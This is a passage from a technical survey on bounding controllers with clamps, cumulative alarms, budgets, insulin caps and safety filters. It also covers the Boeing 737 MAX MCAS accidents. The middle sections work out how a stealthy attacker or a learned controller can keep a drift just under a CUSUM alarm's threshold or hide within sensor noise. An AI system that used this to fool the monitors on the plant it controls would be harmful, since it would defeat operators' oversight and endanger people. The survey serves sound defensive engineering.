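*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared disturbances with equal total budgets. Those planned several steps ahead generally lowered scores more than those chosen one step at a time, although the advantage shrank at large budgets. A low score doesn't necessarily mean there was an accident. In one run, a simulated spacecraft landed, then took off again and hovered until time ran out. It lost points for wasting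 fuel but didn't crash.

Falls are a more direct measure of harm. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that would topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot, while keeping the size and rate of change of the disturbances within realistic bounds. They found sequences that toppled the robot on flat ground, even with a controller that had performed well in a robotics competition held underground. At first, the disturbances switched abruptly between extremes, much like the worst input for the mast. When the researchers penalised abrupt changes, the search found smoother sequences that also caused falls.

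In a simpler simulation, they allowed sideways pushes from one side only and retrained the robot to withstand them. When a new search allowed pushes from both sides, the robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side the retraining had not covered.

Studies from 2026 mostly found that optimised attacks do more harm than random ones. *BadWAM* (2026) reports that optimised changes to a robot's camera images were consistently more harmful than random changes of the same maximum size. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that an optimised method did more harm than every comparable random method in 12 of 15 settings with simulated cars and drones.

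*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tested the timing of interruptions to a controller's communications. Learned timing made a simulated quadrotor fail after an average of 0.65 seconds of interruption, compared with 0.92 for regular timing and 1.83 for a method that chose greedily at each moment. The greedy method did less harm than regular timing despite having more information. Against some other controllers, regular timing was more effective than learned timing.

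These exceptions occur because the searches were imperfect. A perfect search would do at least as much harm as the regular pattern, because it could always copy that pattern. A search that finds no dangerous commands within the limits may therefore have missed some that a more capable controller might find.

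## Slow drift within the limits

Harm can build up over minutes or months from steps that would each be harmless alone, because a limit on each step doesn't limit the total change. A controller that may change a pump's speed by up to 1% a day can multiply that speed by 2.7 in 100 days and by almost 38 in a year.

### Small steps and moving reference points

A plant that accumulates its input, such as the tank that overflowed at a fixed valve opening, can drift even when the controller's output is constant. If a pump running at a constant, nearly normal speed raises the level by one millimetre an hour, the water will reach a rim half a metre above it in about three weeks. That is ample time by the time-to-harm test, but only if somebody notices the drift, and nothing looks unusual at any single moment.

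Many alarms compare the present with the recent past, which makes slow drift harder to detect. Suppose a monitor compares each day's temperature in a cold store with the average of the previous seven days and sounds if they differ by more than 2 degrees. When the temperature rises steadily, the average equals the temperature four days earlier, so a rise of half a degree a day never sounds the alarm, and after 100 days the store is 50 degrees warmer. Averaging over 30 days lowers the largest undetected drift to about 0.13 degrees a day, or 13 degrees in 100 days. But the alarm then sounds for longer after an intended change, such as a new setting for a different product, because the average takes longer to catch up. The drifting window of NASA's floating limiter had the same weakness.

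### An alarm that adds up deviations

An alarm can also add up small deviations. At each step, a monitor predicts how far the plant should move and subtracts this from how far the sensors show it has moved. Let r(k) be the difference at step k. The cumulative sum or CUSUM alarm keeps a running total,

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b),

and sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b is the deviation per step that the engineers accept as normal. Larger deviations raise the total and smaller ones lower it, though never below zero. After an alarm, the total starts again from zero.

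A steady deviation of exactly b leaves the total at zero, so the alarm never sounds. With b = 0.1, a plant that integrates the deviation once drifts 100 units in 1,000 steps.

The formula also gives the worst case. At every step, S(k) − S(k−1) is at least |r(k)| − b. If S starts at zero and never exceeds τ, the deviations over n steps therefore satisfy

|r(1)| + … + |r(n)| ≤ n·b + τ.

With τ = 2, the plant can drift 102 units in 1,000 steps without an alarm. A clamp of one unit per step would alone allow 1,000 units. The alarm therefore cuts the worst-case drift by about 90%, but the drift can still grow without limit. In a plant that loses 10% of its deviation at each step, the deviation can never exceed b/0.1 + τ, or 3 units, without an alarm.

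Drifts just above the allowance do sound the alarm, but late. The table uses b = 0.1 and τ = 2.

| Steady deviation per step | Steps until the alarm | Distance moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 0.11 | 201 | 22 |
| 0.1 | Never | 100 after 1,000 steps |

A lower allowance b would catch slower drifts, but sensor noise limits how low it can go. If r is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its average size is 0.80σ. If b is below that value, S keeps climbing and the alarm sounds repeatedly even when the plant is healthy. Raising the threshold τ makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delays in the table. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold to achieve a desired false alarm rate.

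A simpler alarm checks each deviation separately. Limiting it to one false alarm per 1,000 steps requires a threshold of 3.29σ, which permits a drift of 3.29σ at every step. A CUSUM alarm with b = σ permits a drift of σ per step, plus τ once. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) also reports that CUSUM gives tighter bounds than the simpler alarm. In the paper's worst case, the attacker raises S to the threshold and holds it there. In a plant with one integrator, this produces the n·b + τ given above.

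To do this, the attacker must know the noise as well as the plant and the alarm. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) assumes an attacker who can read the sensors and knows exactly how the monitor makes its predictions. A fault that adds a constant drift leaves the noise in place. With b = σ, a drift above about 0.73σ per step then makes S climb. The CUSUM bound is therefore pessimistic for an ordinary fault, but more realistic for a capable controller that has learned what will not trigger the alarm.

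*Model-based Randomness Monitor* adds a check that the deviations don't keep to one side. The attacker's best response is to push as hard as the alarm allows as often as possible, and to fill the remaining steps with tiny deviations the other way. If half the steps must go the other way, the check halves the drift that the simpler alarm permits. A check on signs alone barely reduces the drift given by the CUSUM formula above, because a deviation of 2b followed by one just below zero still averages nearly b per step.

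Output limits and alarms also work together to restrict an attacker. In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), the attacker must keep the chance of detection low and keep the sum of the normal command and the attacker's addition within the actuator's limits.

### Drift that the sensors don't show

These alarms work only if the sensors detect the drift. Suppose an operator monitors the total volume of water in two tanks. If a faulty controller pumps water from one tank to the other, the reading stays the same until one of them overflows. Even a slow, constant flow eventually causes an overflow, so a clamp only delays it.

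Some plants have less obvious hidden motions, called zero dynamics, in which several states change together while the measured output stays at zero. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes attacks that follow these motions. If the motion is unstable, it grows exponentially, and so does the input that keeps it hidden. A clamp eventually limits that input, and the attack then begins to show in the sensor readings.

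*Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) finds that actuator limits expose such attacks on a car's steering in this way. But it warns that small inputs can add up to large deviations if they last long enough, and that saturation may delay recovery after the attack ends.

*Zero Dynamics Attacks Subject to Actuator Saturation* (Wolleswinkel, Mazo and Ferrari, 2025) proves that a perfectly hidden attack fails if every state that the limited actuators can reach without affecting the output is safe. Real sensors are noisy, however, so an attack only has to stay within the noise. In the paper's simulation of a floating wind turbine, the alarm caught a conventional attack before it did damage. A second attack, planned around the actuator limits and allowed to disturb the output about as much as the noise did, took the turbine out of its safe range before the alarm sounded. Limits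 can stop both perfectly hidden attacks and attacks hidden in noise, but only if they are tight enough that every state such an attack can reach is safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show how a limit on each action can fail when the action repeats. The system involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software with fixed rules, not a learned controller.

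Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines were larger than those of earlier models and sat higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. When a sensor indicated a high angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

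Boeing capped how far each activation could move the stabiliser, and raised the cap during development. The original cap was 0.6 degrees, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds, Boeing raised the cap to 2.5 degrees at those speeds, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high speeds. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its centred position. Its speed was also limited to 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full 2.5-degree activation took a little over nine seconds.

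Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset MCAS. If the sensor's angle reading was still high five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesign, explains that a trim input of any length was enough to reset MCAS, and that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position.

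With the original cap, seven uncorrected activations would have moved the stabiliser from its centred position to the nose-down stop. KNKT concluded that two were enough with the new cap. At the recorded rate, this takes about 16 seconds of movement and a five-second pause. If the pilots reverse 2 degrees of every 2.5, the stabiliser still reaches the stop, because the remaining half-degrees add up to more than the required 4.2 degrees in nine cycles. Further activations could occur only if the pilots used the trim switches, but a short tap was enough to allow the next one.

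During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each activation before the next. In that case, the cap on one activation would also limit the total movement. Boeing classified an unintended activation as "major", a category that did not require the more rigorous failure analyses, and kept this classification after raising the cap. KNKT's report includes Boeing's account that a simulator evaluation covered the full authority at low speed, but KNKT found that no simulator test let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees.

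On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor, although the aircraft had two. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes two early activations, then a pause of almost two minutes while the flaps were out. After the crew retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. If each activation had reached the cap, the commands would have totalled more than 50 degrees, about three times the stabiliser's full range.

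The captain countered the automatic nose-down trim commands well enough to keep control, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds; the regulatory limit for brief two-handed use is 75 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, and they landed safely.

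On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading and only a few MCAS activations, killing 157 people. The captain corrected the first activation in part and the second in full, which left the aircraft out of trim. The crew then cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure for a runaway stabiliser requires, but had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorded data indicate that the power was on again about half a minute before impact. After two very short trim inputs, MCAS activated once more and the nose dropped.

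A tighter cap on each activation would have slowed the accumulation, but other failures contributed. A workshop had probably miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not cover MCAS. The false reading also set off several other alerts, which can increase pilots' workload, according to the NTSB.

Boeing's redesign limits how far MCAS's commands can accumulate. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the angle must fall before it can activate again. If the pilots interrupt it with the trim switches, it can later complete only the rest of the original command. Regardless of earlier commands, it also stops at a stabiliser position that leaves the pilots enough control through the elevators, the smaller surfaces that the column moves. A separate check prevents MCAS from using a sensor whose reading differs from the other's by more than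 5.5 degrees. The FAA concluded that safety no longer depended on the pilots reacting immediately.

### Budgets and envelopes

An engineer can limit accumulation in several ways, each with a different drawback when conditions really change. In the table, a controller adjusts a quantity that starts at zero, and conditions later require it to be 20 units.

| Limit | Furthest from zero after 1,000 steps | Response when 20 units are needed |
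|---|---|---|
| Rolling budget: 5 units of movement in any 100 steps | 50 | Arrives after 300 steps |
| Lifetime budget: 10 units of movement in total | 10 | Stops at 10 and cannot move back |
| Fixed envelope: within 10 units of a reference | 10 | Stops at 10 but can move back |
| Cap on accumulated effect: 10 units active, fading by 1% per step | 10 active, about 110 delivered | Holds 10 active |

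A rolling budget blocks bursts but still permits a steady drift, because old movements drop out of the count even if their effects remain. It suits a plant whose operators will eventually notice a drift. When conditions change suddenly, the controller has to wait for its budget to renew, and the plant may come to harm in the meantime.

A lifetime budget stops the drift. But if it counts movement in both directions, ordinary corrections use it up, and the controller then stays wherever it happens to be until somebody reviews the situation and grants more. If the reviewer does this routinely, the lifetime budget becomes a rolling one. The one-activation rule in the new MCAS is a budget that renews only when the angle of attack has fallen, not with time. The rule has little downside, since an aircraft without further help from MCAS is still controllable and its column merely feels too light.

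A budget must also count whatever the plant accumulates. A budget that counts only changes in a pump's speed would not protect a tank whose level rises by a millimetre an hour while the pump runs at a constant speed.

A controller can move back and forth inside a fixed envelope indefinitely. The envelope's reference must be independent of the controller's recent behaviour, as the stabiliser position in the new MCAS is. If conditions move the right value outside the envelope, the controller cannot reach it until somebody moves the reference. Frequent small adjustments to the reference would bring back the drift that the envelope was meant to prevent.

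### Insulin on board

Automated insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes limit the accumulated effect of their doses. A sensor measures glucose, and a controller adds small doses to a steady background supply called basal insulin. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a controller that responds only to the current reading can give several doses before the first has taken full effect. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose.

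The controller therefore estimates the insulin on board, which is the insulin that it has delivered but that has not finished acting, from past doses and a decay curve. In *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, the insulin required to bring glucose G down to a reference level is

required = (G − G_ref)/CF,

where CF is how far one unit lowers this person's glucose. The dose may exceed the basal amount only by the required insulin minus the insulin on board. If enough is already active, the controller may give no more than the basal dose. A separate cap applies to each dose.

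Suppose glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre, the reference is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The person needs 1.5 units. If 1.2 units from earlier doses are still active, the controller may add 0.3. A cap of 0.3 extra units on each dose would allow the same first dose, but with a dose every five minutes it would allow 3.6 units in an hour, enough to lower glucose to 36, which is dangerously low.

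Unlike a rolling budget, this cap releases capacity only as the effect wears off. In a plant where effects never wear off, such as a tank without a drain, the controller could regain capacity only by pumping water out.

The cap works with learned controllers too. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* puts a learned policy, which chooses extra insulin doses called boluses, inside a system with an outer safety layer. When the estimated insulin on board nears its cap, that layer changes the glucose target so that delivery stops.

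A fixed insulin cap can become unsuitable when a person's needs change. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* calls the choice of cap critical because insulin requirements vary within a day and from day to day. In an earlier trial with 20 people, the researchers calculated each person's cap in advance for a single meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. That cap may be too tight for a larger meal, leaving glucose high, and too loose on a day when the person needs less insulin than usual.

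*Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* therefore adjusts the cap. It calculates lower, middle and upper values from the patient's normal basal and meal doses, and chooses between them according to how the patient's response differs from the model's prediction. A misleading estimate can lead to the wrong choice, but with only three values to choose from, repeated errors cannot keep raising the cap.

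The total must also include every source of insulin. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a 2024 position statement by two diabetes associations, the "active insulin" shown on the MiniMed 780G pump includes boluses but not basal insulin, even when the controller has automatically raised the basal rate. After hours of raised delivery, more insulin may be acting than the display shows.

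The pregnancy algorithm counts the controller's doses relative to the basal profile, so its cap shifts if the profile changes. If a program that learns a person's needs raised the profile by 1% a day, the cap would not count the extra insulin. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* describes a safeguard that records the insulin on board and basal rates that preceded episodes of low glucose. If a proposed increase comes too close to one of these combinations, the program cuts the present rate by 5% instead. This check can't act until the person has had at least one such episode, and an old episode may hold the rate down after the person's needs have risen.

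## Limits that depend on the state

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, it needs 57 metres if its braking is limited to 3.5 m/s², and 25 metres if it can brake at 8 m/s². No fixed cap on acceleration works at both 200 metres and 60 metres from a stationary lorry, because a cap low enough to prevent a crash at 60 metres would force the car to brake everywhere. A limit that depends on the state, like the cap on active insulin, can let the car accelerate when it has room and make it brake when it does not.

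### Checking for a way out

A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuators and checks each proposed action against the current state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a version that simulates the near future at every step:

1. Predict the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. From there, simulate a fallback, such as full braking, for a fixed time.
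3. If the simulated plant reaches a known safe state without passing through a dangerous one, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 57.99 metres away and need 58.29 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action. Holding the speed would leave 58 metres, of which the car needs 57.1 to stop, so the filter would accept that command. A tenth of a second later, the filter would reject the same command and brake, and the car would stop just under a metre from the lorry.

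The filter accepts only actions that leave the plant in a state from which the fallback still works. If the plant starts in such a state and the model is correct, the filter always has a safe action available, whatever the policy outputs.

### Control barrier functions

This filter switches abruptly from the policy's command to full braking. Many others look for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, set out the standard method. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is negative in every forbidden state and zero or positive elsewhere. The filter then requires

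dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant γ times h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. If some permitted input meets this condition in every state where h is at least zero, h is a control barrier function. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and u within the actuator limits.

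For the car, let d be the distance to the lorry and u the acceleration. The obvious choice, h = d, fails because d changes at the rate −v, and the present acceleration has no immediate effect on that. A better choice is the distance left over after a full stop,

h = d − v²/(2a).

Its rate of change is −v·(1 + u/a), so with α(h) = γh the condition becomes

u ≤ a·(γh/v − 1).

With a single input, the solution is the smaller of the policy's command and this bound. The table uses a speed of 20 m/s, a = 3.5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, for a policy whose acceleration already has a fixed cap of 2 m/s².

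| Distance to the lorry | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 100 m or more | 2 m/s² (the fixed cap) |
| 80 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 70 m | −1.25 m/s² |
| 60 m | −3.0 m/s² |
| 57.1 m | −3.5 m/s² |

At 10 metres per second the car needs 14 metres to stop, so at a distance of 60 metres the filter does not change the policy's commands. At the boundary of the car's recoverable region, the filter requires exactly the car's maximum braking, so a solution exists throughout the region.

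A clamp whose cap depends on the state can take almost as little computation as a fixed one. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) uses one for each positioning joint. It limits the joint's speed toward its end stop to five times the remaining distance per second. At 0.1 radians from the stop, the limit is 0.5 radians per second.

### Why the actuator limits belong inside

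Suppose the filter assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s², but a limiter after it allows only 3.5 m/s². If the filter waits until the last moment, it starts to brake 25 metres from the lorry, and the car hits the lorry at 15 m/s even though both components worked as designed. Gacsi and colleagues warn that an arbitrary h may not be a valid barrier function when the inputs are bounded, and that finding a valid one is hard.

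A rate limit makes the safe set even smaller. If the braking can change no faster than 5 m/s³, a car holding a steady 20 metres per second needs 64 metres to stop instead of 57. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the braking begins, it needs 75 metres. The filter must therefore include the limiter's last output in the state.

*Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found a similar effect in a simulated aircraft. The filter had to keep the angle of attack below 15 degrees when the command was for 20 degrees. One choice of barrier parameters drove the control surfaces to their rate limit, which was about as much as the filter could do. A gentler choice enforced the same 15-degree limit without reaching the rate limit.

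*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) includes both magnitude and rate limits in the calculation for a similar aircraft. It notes that meeting the conditions at each sample doesn't prove safety between samples. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and sampled ten times a second moves two metres between samples.

### Proven backup manoeuvres

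For most plants, nobody can write down a simple equivalent of the car's stopping distance. The backup set method needs only a backup controller that respects the actuator limits and a small set of states in which that controller keeps the plant safe indefinitely. For the car, the controller could apply full braking and the set could be standstill. The filter then treats a state as safe if, in simulation, the backup controller brings the plant from that state into the small set without passing through an unsafe state.

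van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, explain that with suitable parameters the filter's optimisation problem then has a solution in every such state, even with bounded inputs. The price is computing time. The filter must also work out how the simulated path would shift if the present state were slightly different, which for n state variables means solving n + n² differential equations at every step. That is 6 for the car and 72 for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

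The backup itself has to be safe. Gacsi and colleagues study a car braking on a road that is icy on one side, where full braking can make the car spin. Their backup controller steadies the car's rotation and sideways slip, and the filter limits braking so that this backup stays available. They tested the method in simulation and note that it works only if the driver turns the wheel slowly.

A cheaper filter blends the two commands,

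u = (1 − λ)·u_policy + λ·u_backup,

where λ rises from near 0 in safe states to 1 at the boundary. If the policy keeps pushing towards danger, the blend can oscillate at the boundary, as it did in van Wijk and colleagues' simulation of a simple braking problem. They avoid this by computing the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions.

### A dynamic filter in place of a clamp

*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2021) replaces a constant clamp with a filter that needs no sensors, because it uses only the controller's past and present commands. Unlike a clamp, a filter can treat a steady push differently from a rapidly alternating one. For the slender mast described earlier, a filter could block commands that alternate in time with the sway and let a steady push through.

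The method requires a linear plant that is stable on its own. The filter has an internal state z and turns the controller's command u_c into

u_f = C·z + D·u_c, with dz/dt = A·z + B·u_c.

An optimisation program searches for the matrices A, B, C and D. One constraint is that an ellipsoid containing every state the plant and filter can reach must lie inside the safe set. Another constraint caps how much the filter may alter the commands at any frequency, at 61% in the published example.

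That example, a simulation with two actuators, is weak evidence for the approach. The filter multiplies fast and slow commands alike by about 0.46, so it does little more than reduce the gain by a fixed factor. According to the published numbers, the plant was also safe without the filter, since neither actuator's state can exceed 1.33 and the safe range extends to about 8. The ellipsoid used to bound the unfiltered plant's states was too loose to show this. Escudero and colleagues suggest adding secure sensor measurements, which would make the filter less restrictive.

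### Policies with built-in guarantees

A policy can also have a stability condition in its structure. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, split the output into a magnitude and a direction:

u_t = |M_t(w) + a_t(x₀)|·D_t(x).

A neural network D uses the state x to choose the direction, whose size never exceeds 1. The magnitude depends on the plant's past disturbances w and its starting state x₀. M and a are built so that the magnitude fades once the disturbances do. The output therefore fades whatever direction D chooses, and a plant that is stable on its own settles. This is like the capped correction to a trusted controller, except that the cap shrinks when nothing is disturbing the plant.

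The policy calculates each disturbance as the difference between the plant's state and the state its model predicted. If the model is wrong, the policy's own actions show up as disturbances and can feed on themselves. Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop remains stable if

gain of M < 1 / (gain of the model error × (gain of the plant + 1)).

With a plant gain of 4 and a model error of 0.1, M's gain must be below 2. Without a model, the policy has no M term and the magnitude depends only on the starting state and the elapsed time, so the policy can do little about a gust that arrives late.

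In a simulation with two vehicles in a narrow corridor, these policies did about as well as an ordinary neural network. The guarantee covers stability but not collision avoidance, which training only encouraged through a penalty.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) guarantees that the plant stays in a safe set by letting the policy choose only from a list of feedback laws, each of which provably keeps the plant in that set. Any sequence of choices also keeps it there, so even an untrained policy is safe. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) applies the idea to a hovering quadcopter. The drawback is that the policy cannot do anything the listed laws don't allow.

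### Clamps and filters on real machines

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a clamp and a filter on real hardware, a modified F-16 fighter. It reports 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, during which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

The researchers limited the g-force by clamping its commanded value to between 0.2 and 4 g. This works because the g-force settles at the commanded value after a short lag. It never overshoots in their simplified model, but in flight it exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

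Changes in altitude add up over time, so a clamp on the same command could not have kept the aircraft above its floor of 18,700 feet. The flight tests used a blended filter to enforce altitude limits and a geofence (a boundary on the map), with a level 180-degree turn as the backup maneuver. The aircraft stayed within these limits throughout. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down, much like the blended controller in the braking simulation. The system is also meant to supervise AI pilots, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

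Researchers have tested clamps and filters on learned policies separately, on different machines and tasks. *SwingBot* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to swing from its arms and found that clipping the policy's commands to the robot's measured joint limits was necessary to succeed on the real robot. Without clipping, the simulator produced torques that the hardware did not reproduce.

*Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses simple clamps on a four-legged Unitree Go2. One keeps each joint's target within 1.3 radians of the measured angle, and another limits the target's change to 0.7 radians per update. At 250 updates per second, the second clamp still allows the target to move at 175 radians per second, so it can clip a single wild command but hardly restricts a sustained movement. According to the paper, these thresholds are not formal safety bounds.

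Filters on learned policies have prevented collisions, but some interfere with the task. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and generate short sequences of movements. Pushing the arm sideways to avoid a person may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, so this filter only slows or stops the arm along its intended path. The policy observes images and joint angles but not speed, so slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

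In three simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 72% of the time on average with the path-keeping filter and 4% with a barrier function filter. An unprotected controller succeeded 91% of the time. In real-world tests, an arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. Task success was 37% better with the path-keeping filter than with filters that change the arm's path.

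Smoother barrier functions can do better than those in these tests. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), one guided a real arm's diffusion policy to safe and successful lifts in 80% of trials, although it too occasionally pushed the policy into unfamiliar states. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested a single-camera filter in 180 runs of a wheeled robot. The filter raised the share of collision-free runs for several kinds of policy, including ones trained by reinforcement learning.

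Limits that depend on the state also made a large difference in tests with conventional planners. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot completed all ten obstacle courses when a learned filter checked its planner, and at most four without the filter. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), a robot arm carrying a heavy load was safe in 30% of runs with a plain planner, 40% with a filter added, and 80% when the planner took the safety condition into account from the start.

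A robot-arm benchmark in *Behavior--Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) suggests why planning ahead helps. When a force pushed the arm towards the edge of its workspace, reactive clipping let it move 0.104 metres, while a predictive controller started deviating from the requested motion before the arm reached the boundary and kept it within 0.0601 metres.

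### Wrong models and wrong measurements

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 3.5 to 2.5 m/s², a filter that starts braking 57 metres from the lorry lets the car hit the lorry at 10.7 m/s. The engineer can design the filter for 2.5 m/s², but it will then start braking 80 metres away even on a dry road.

Another remedy is to estimate the model's error during operation. *Neural Barriers* (2026) tested a filter that does this in physical experiments with changing wind. An earlier adaptive filter violated its limits when conditions changed drastically. The new filter greatly reduced the violations and kept less distance from obstacles than a filter designed for a fixed worst case.

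Small errors matter less if h reaches zero some way before a collision. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), h dipped slightly below zero on a real quadrotor, but the aircraft still met all the original safety constraints.

Measurements can be wrong too. If the sensor overestimates the gap by 20 metres, the car brakes 20 metres late and hits the lorry at 11.8 metres per second. When the largest possible error is known, the filter can subtract it from the measured gap. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method in this way, with guarantees that hold when inputs and estimation errors are both bounded. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses the harder case where an attacker deceives the perception model. The margin doesn't protect against errors larger than the assumed bound, which is a good reason to give the filter its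 own sensor, as in the independent emergency braking tested with openpilot.

A filter also protects only against the dangers its designers specified. For example, a filter that monitors only the lorry ahead does not protect a cyclist alongside. In several test tasks in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the barrier conditions did not cover every constraint the benchmark scored, and the policy had to learn the rest.

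### When no safe action exists

If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, braking at 3.5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, so the software needs a fallback rule. Passing on the policy's command could be disastrous, while full braking would at least reduce the impact speed to 11 metres per second.

One such rule is to relax the safety condition as little as possible while still obeying the actuator limits. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a stability condition by adding a heavily penalised variable that measures how far the condition is from being met. A filter can also choose the less harmful failure. In *FAITH* (2026), a humanoid robot has to stay upright and outside a forbidden region.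 When a push is too hard for it to do both, it falls away from the region and protects its head and hands.

The filter can also have wider limits than the policy. If the policy may brake at up to 3.5 m/s² but the filter may use the car's full 8 m/s², the car stops in 25 metres, without hitting the pedestrian. This works only if the tight clamp sits between the policy and the filter, because a clamp placed after the filter would limit the filter's braking too.

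A better backup manoeuvre also leaves fewer states without a safe action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a backup for a simulated quadrotor flying a loop beneath a ceiling. With the trained backup, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% with a backup derived from equations. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%.

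### The cost of caution

Margins for all these errors make a filter intervene earlier, and so does a smaller γ. With γ = 1, the car at 20 metres per second must start braking 77 metres from the lorry, and with γ = 0.5 it must start at 97 metres. In the F-16, the filter began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor.

Such caution can reduce task success. In *SAGE* (2026), a filter for simulated robots that carry loads together cut collision steps from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. A training method designed to work with the filter raised success to 71.0%, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand. The drop in success isn't always so clear. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated robot policy that acts on images and instructions in ordinary language. The share of episodes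 with collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success barely changed, from 62.9% to 61.4%.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found in simulation and with a small real drone that policies perform better if they train with the filter in place. In the quadrotor study, adding the filter only after training gave 100% safety but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. However, a policy trained with the filter may come to depend on it. In the same study, removing the filter after training with it reduced safety to 0%.

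A controller that keeps learning in operation also has to disregard the filter's corrections when it learns, just as adaptive controllers disregard a limiter's corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to a fixed-wing drone.

### What a plain clamp still adds

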